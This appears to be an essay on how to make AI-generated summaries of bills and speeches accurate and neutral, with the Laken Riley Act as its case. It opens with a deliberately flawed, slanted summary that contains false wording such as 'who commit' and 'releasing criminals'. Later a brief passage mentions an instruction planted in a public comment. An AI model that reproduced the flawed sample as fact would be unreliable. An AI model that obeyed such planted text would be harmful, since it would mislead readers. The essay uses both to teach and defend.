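Here is a deliberately flawed summary of the signed law:

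> The Laken Riley Act strengthens immigration enforcement by requiring the detention of illegal aliens who commit burglary, theft, larceny or shoplifting. It limits court injunctions and lets states hold federal officials accountable for releasing criminals.

It sounds plausible because most of its faults come from real documents.

| Wording | Where a model could find it | What is wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
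| "strengthens" | BillTrack50's AI summary has "strengthening" | It praises the act | Scope |
| "illegal aliens" | The sponsor's press release | The act uses "alien" without the adjective | Contested terms |
| "who commit" | The heading of section 2 | An arrest is enough | False statements |
| The four crimes | The CRS summary of the introduced bill | It omits the Senate's additions | Version |
| "limits court injunctions" | The heading of section 3(f) | The section lifts a limit | Existing law |
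| "releasing criminals" | Invented here | It treats people as guilty before trial | Attribution |

Section 2 is headed "Detention of Certain Aliens Who Commit Theft", but its operative text also covers people who have been arrested or charged without being convicted. A summary that copies the heading therefore introduces both a false statement and a slant.

A summary that follows the draft rules might read:

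> The Laken Riley Act, as signed on 29 January 2025, adds to the crimes for which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) must detain people who are not US citizens or nationals ("aliens" in federal law). The new requirement applies to people who entered without inspection, used fraud to seek immigration benefits or lacked valid entry documents. DHS must detain them even if they have only been arrested or charged, not convicted. The added crimes are burglary, theft, larceny, shoplifting, assault of a law enforcement officer and any crime that results in death or serious bodily injury (section 2). DHS must issue a detainer for these people and take custody of anyone no other authority is holding. State attorneys general may sue over certain federal immigration decisions, such as releasing someone, if the decision harms the state or its residents. A financial loss of more than $100 counts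 as harm. For some of these lawsuits, the act lifts a restriction on broad court orders (section 3).

This version is shorter than the CRS summary and covers more of the act, but it gives only one example of a decision that states can challenge. A state official would probably prefer CRS's full list. Two analysts could agree on the essential provisions before reading either version, then judge which one covers them better.

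Forecasts and arguments need a separate paragraph in a summary. *Federal Laken Riley Act* (2025), a summary by the civic group Citizens Count, adds that "Deportation would likely follow". That may often be right, but the act contains no such forecast, and the group names no source. Axios does attribute its figure, reporting that federal immigration officials warned the law could affect 60,000 people.

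The Economic Policy Institute (2025) mixes a fact with an argument when it objects that people can face "indefinite detention" without a conviction, and that this will "eviscerate due process". A reviewer can check in the act that no conviction is necessary, but a summary should attribute the claim about due process to the institute. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats argue that Congress can't give states a right to sue by statute alone when the Constitution doesn't allow the case. A summary can therefore say that the act "authorises" state lawsuits, but not that courts will hear them.

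### "Alien" and "non-U.S. national"

CRS writes "certain non-U.S. nationals (aliens under federal law)" at first mention, then uses "individual" or "non-U.S. national". It does much the same in its summaries of the House version and of a similar Senate bill, which LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB5* reproduces. So this looks like a settled practice rather than one analyst's choice.

"Non-U.S. national" is a good term because federal immigration law defines an alien as any person who is not a citizen or national of the United States, so the two terms mean exactly the same thing. "Noncitizen" is slightly too broad because it includes US nationals who are not citizens, mostly people from American Samoa. The other common terms are less exact. "Immigrants", the Economic Policy Institute's word, includes naturalised citizens. "Undocumented immigrants", used by Axios and JURIST, and "illegal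 aliens", used by Britt's office, both describe a broader group than the act covers, and each is more common on one side of the debate.

The bracketed term lets readers find the category in the statute and shows them that "alien" is the law's word. Arizona's Legislative Council gave voters no such signal when it put "unborn human being" in its own sentence. But House Republicans objected when the Library of Congress tried to drop "Illegal aliens" from its catalogue, and some of them might see CRS's "non-U.S. national" as another attempt to avoid the law's language. Many readers will also find the term unfamiliar. "People who are not US citizens or nationals" is longer but easier to understand.

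Nobody appears to have tested whether readers from both parties find the CRS formula neutral. A service could test this by showing them versions of one summary that use different terms and asking which side the writer favours. If every term favours someone, the summary should use the most exact one and state which word the statute uses.

### Speeches and manifestos

Speeches need different rules because readers want to know which words the speaker chose. Michigan Public (2025) quotes Representative Randy Feenstra, a Republican from Iowa, who told the House that the act would hold "immigrants who break our laws" accountable for their crimes. Under the rule for bills, a model would change this phrase to "people arrested for certain crimes". That describes the act better, but it makes Feenstra's statement sound more careful than it was. A summary of his speech should quote the phrase, and a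 separate note can explain that the act requires only an arrest.

A summary should also convey tone. If a speaker spends most of a speech attacking opponents and the summary reports only the policy proposals, readers will think the speech was much more polite than it was. A version of the Ideological Turing Test would help here. The speaker's supporters could judge whether the summary states their case fairly, and opponents could judge whether it hides anything embarrassing.

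A manifesto consists mainly of promises, so a faithful summary would use "The party promises to build 100,000 homes" rather than "The party will build 100,000 homes". The model should keep conditions such as "if funds allow", and should check existing law, since parties sometimes promise what the law already requires. Promises have no legal effect yet, so the model can't rank them that way, but it could prioritise specific commitments and those the party emphasises. When it compares several manifestos, it should use the same headings and a similar length for each. These are proposals, although fixed headings did help models represent speakers more evenly in Cunningham and colleagues' test on parliamentary debates.

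### From rules to prompts, training and audits

A service can turn most of the rules into instructions for a model. Since a one-line request for equal attention did little in that test, the instructions should divide the work into steps:

> Use only the attached bill and the attached law it amends. First list whom each provision covers, what it changes, when it starts and ends, and every exception, with section numbers. Then write the summary from that list. Do not rely on a heading or statement of purpose unless the operative text supports it. If you need a law that is not attached, say so.

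The service would have to test this wording against a simpler prompt before relying on it. It should also separate the instructions clearly from the documents. Under OpenAI's 2025 ranking, quoted text has no authority by default, so a model should ignore an instruction in a public comment to describe a bill as popular. That protection works only if the model can tell which text is the comment.

Training examples can teach distinctions that are hard to put into a rule. Anthropic says Claude uses its constitution to construct synthetic training data. A developer could similarly have a model rewrite a good summary several times, adding one fault each time, such as "commit" in place of "arrested for", and train another model to prefer the original. Editors should check the originals first, because even official summaries leave out exceptions.

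The examples should include hard cases. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October 2026 Model Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. Replacing "illegal aliens" is easy, but it is much harder to choose between the full list of lawsuits and a sentence on court orders when there is room for only one. An example of that choice should include the reason for it.

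*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec, its written rules for their behavior. An audit of bill summaries could work the same way, with a separate score for each rule so that good results on version labels don't mask bad results on exceptions.

Auditors also need detailed definitions. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, GPT-5's even-handedness scores differed most from Claude's for Llama 4, which had the lowest score in the original test. Staff who investigated found that the two graders measured even-handedness differently. The graders' high average agreement is less reassuring if they disagree most about the weakest model.

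If auditors find no serious errors in a random sample of 300 summaries, the true error rate could still be about 1%, because the upper end of the 95% confidence range is roughly three divided by the sample size. The auditors should keep the audited bills out of the training examples, because a model trained on the corrected summaries will score better on those bills than on new ones.
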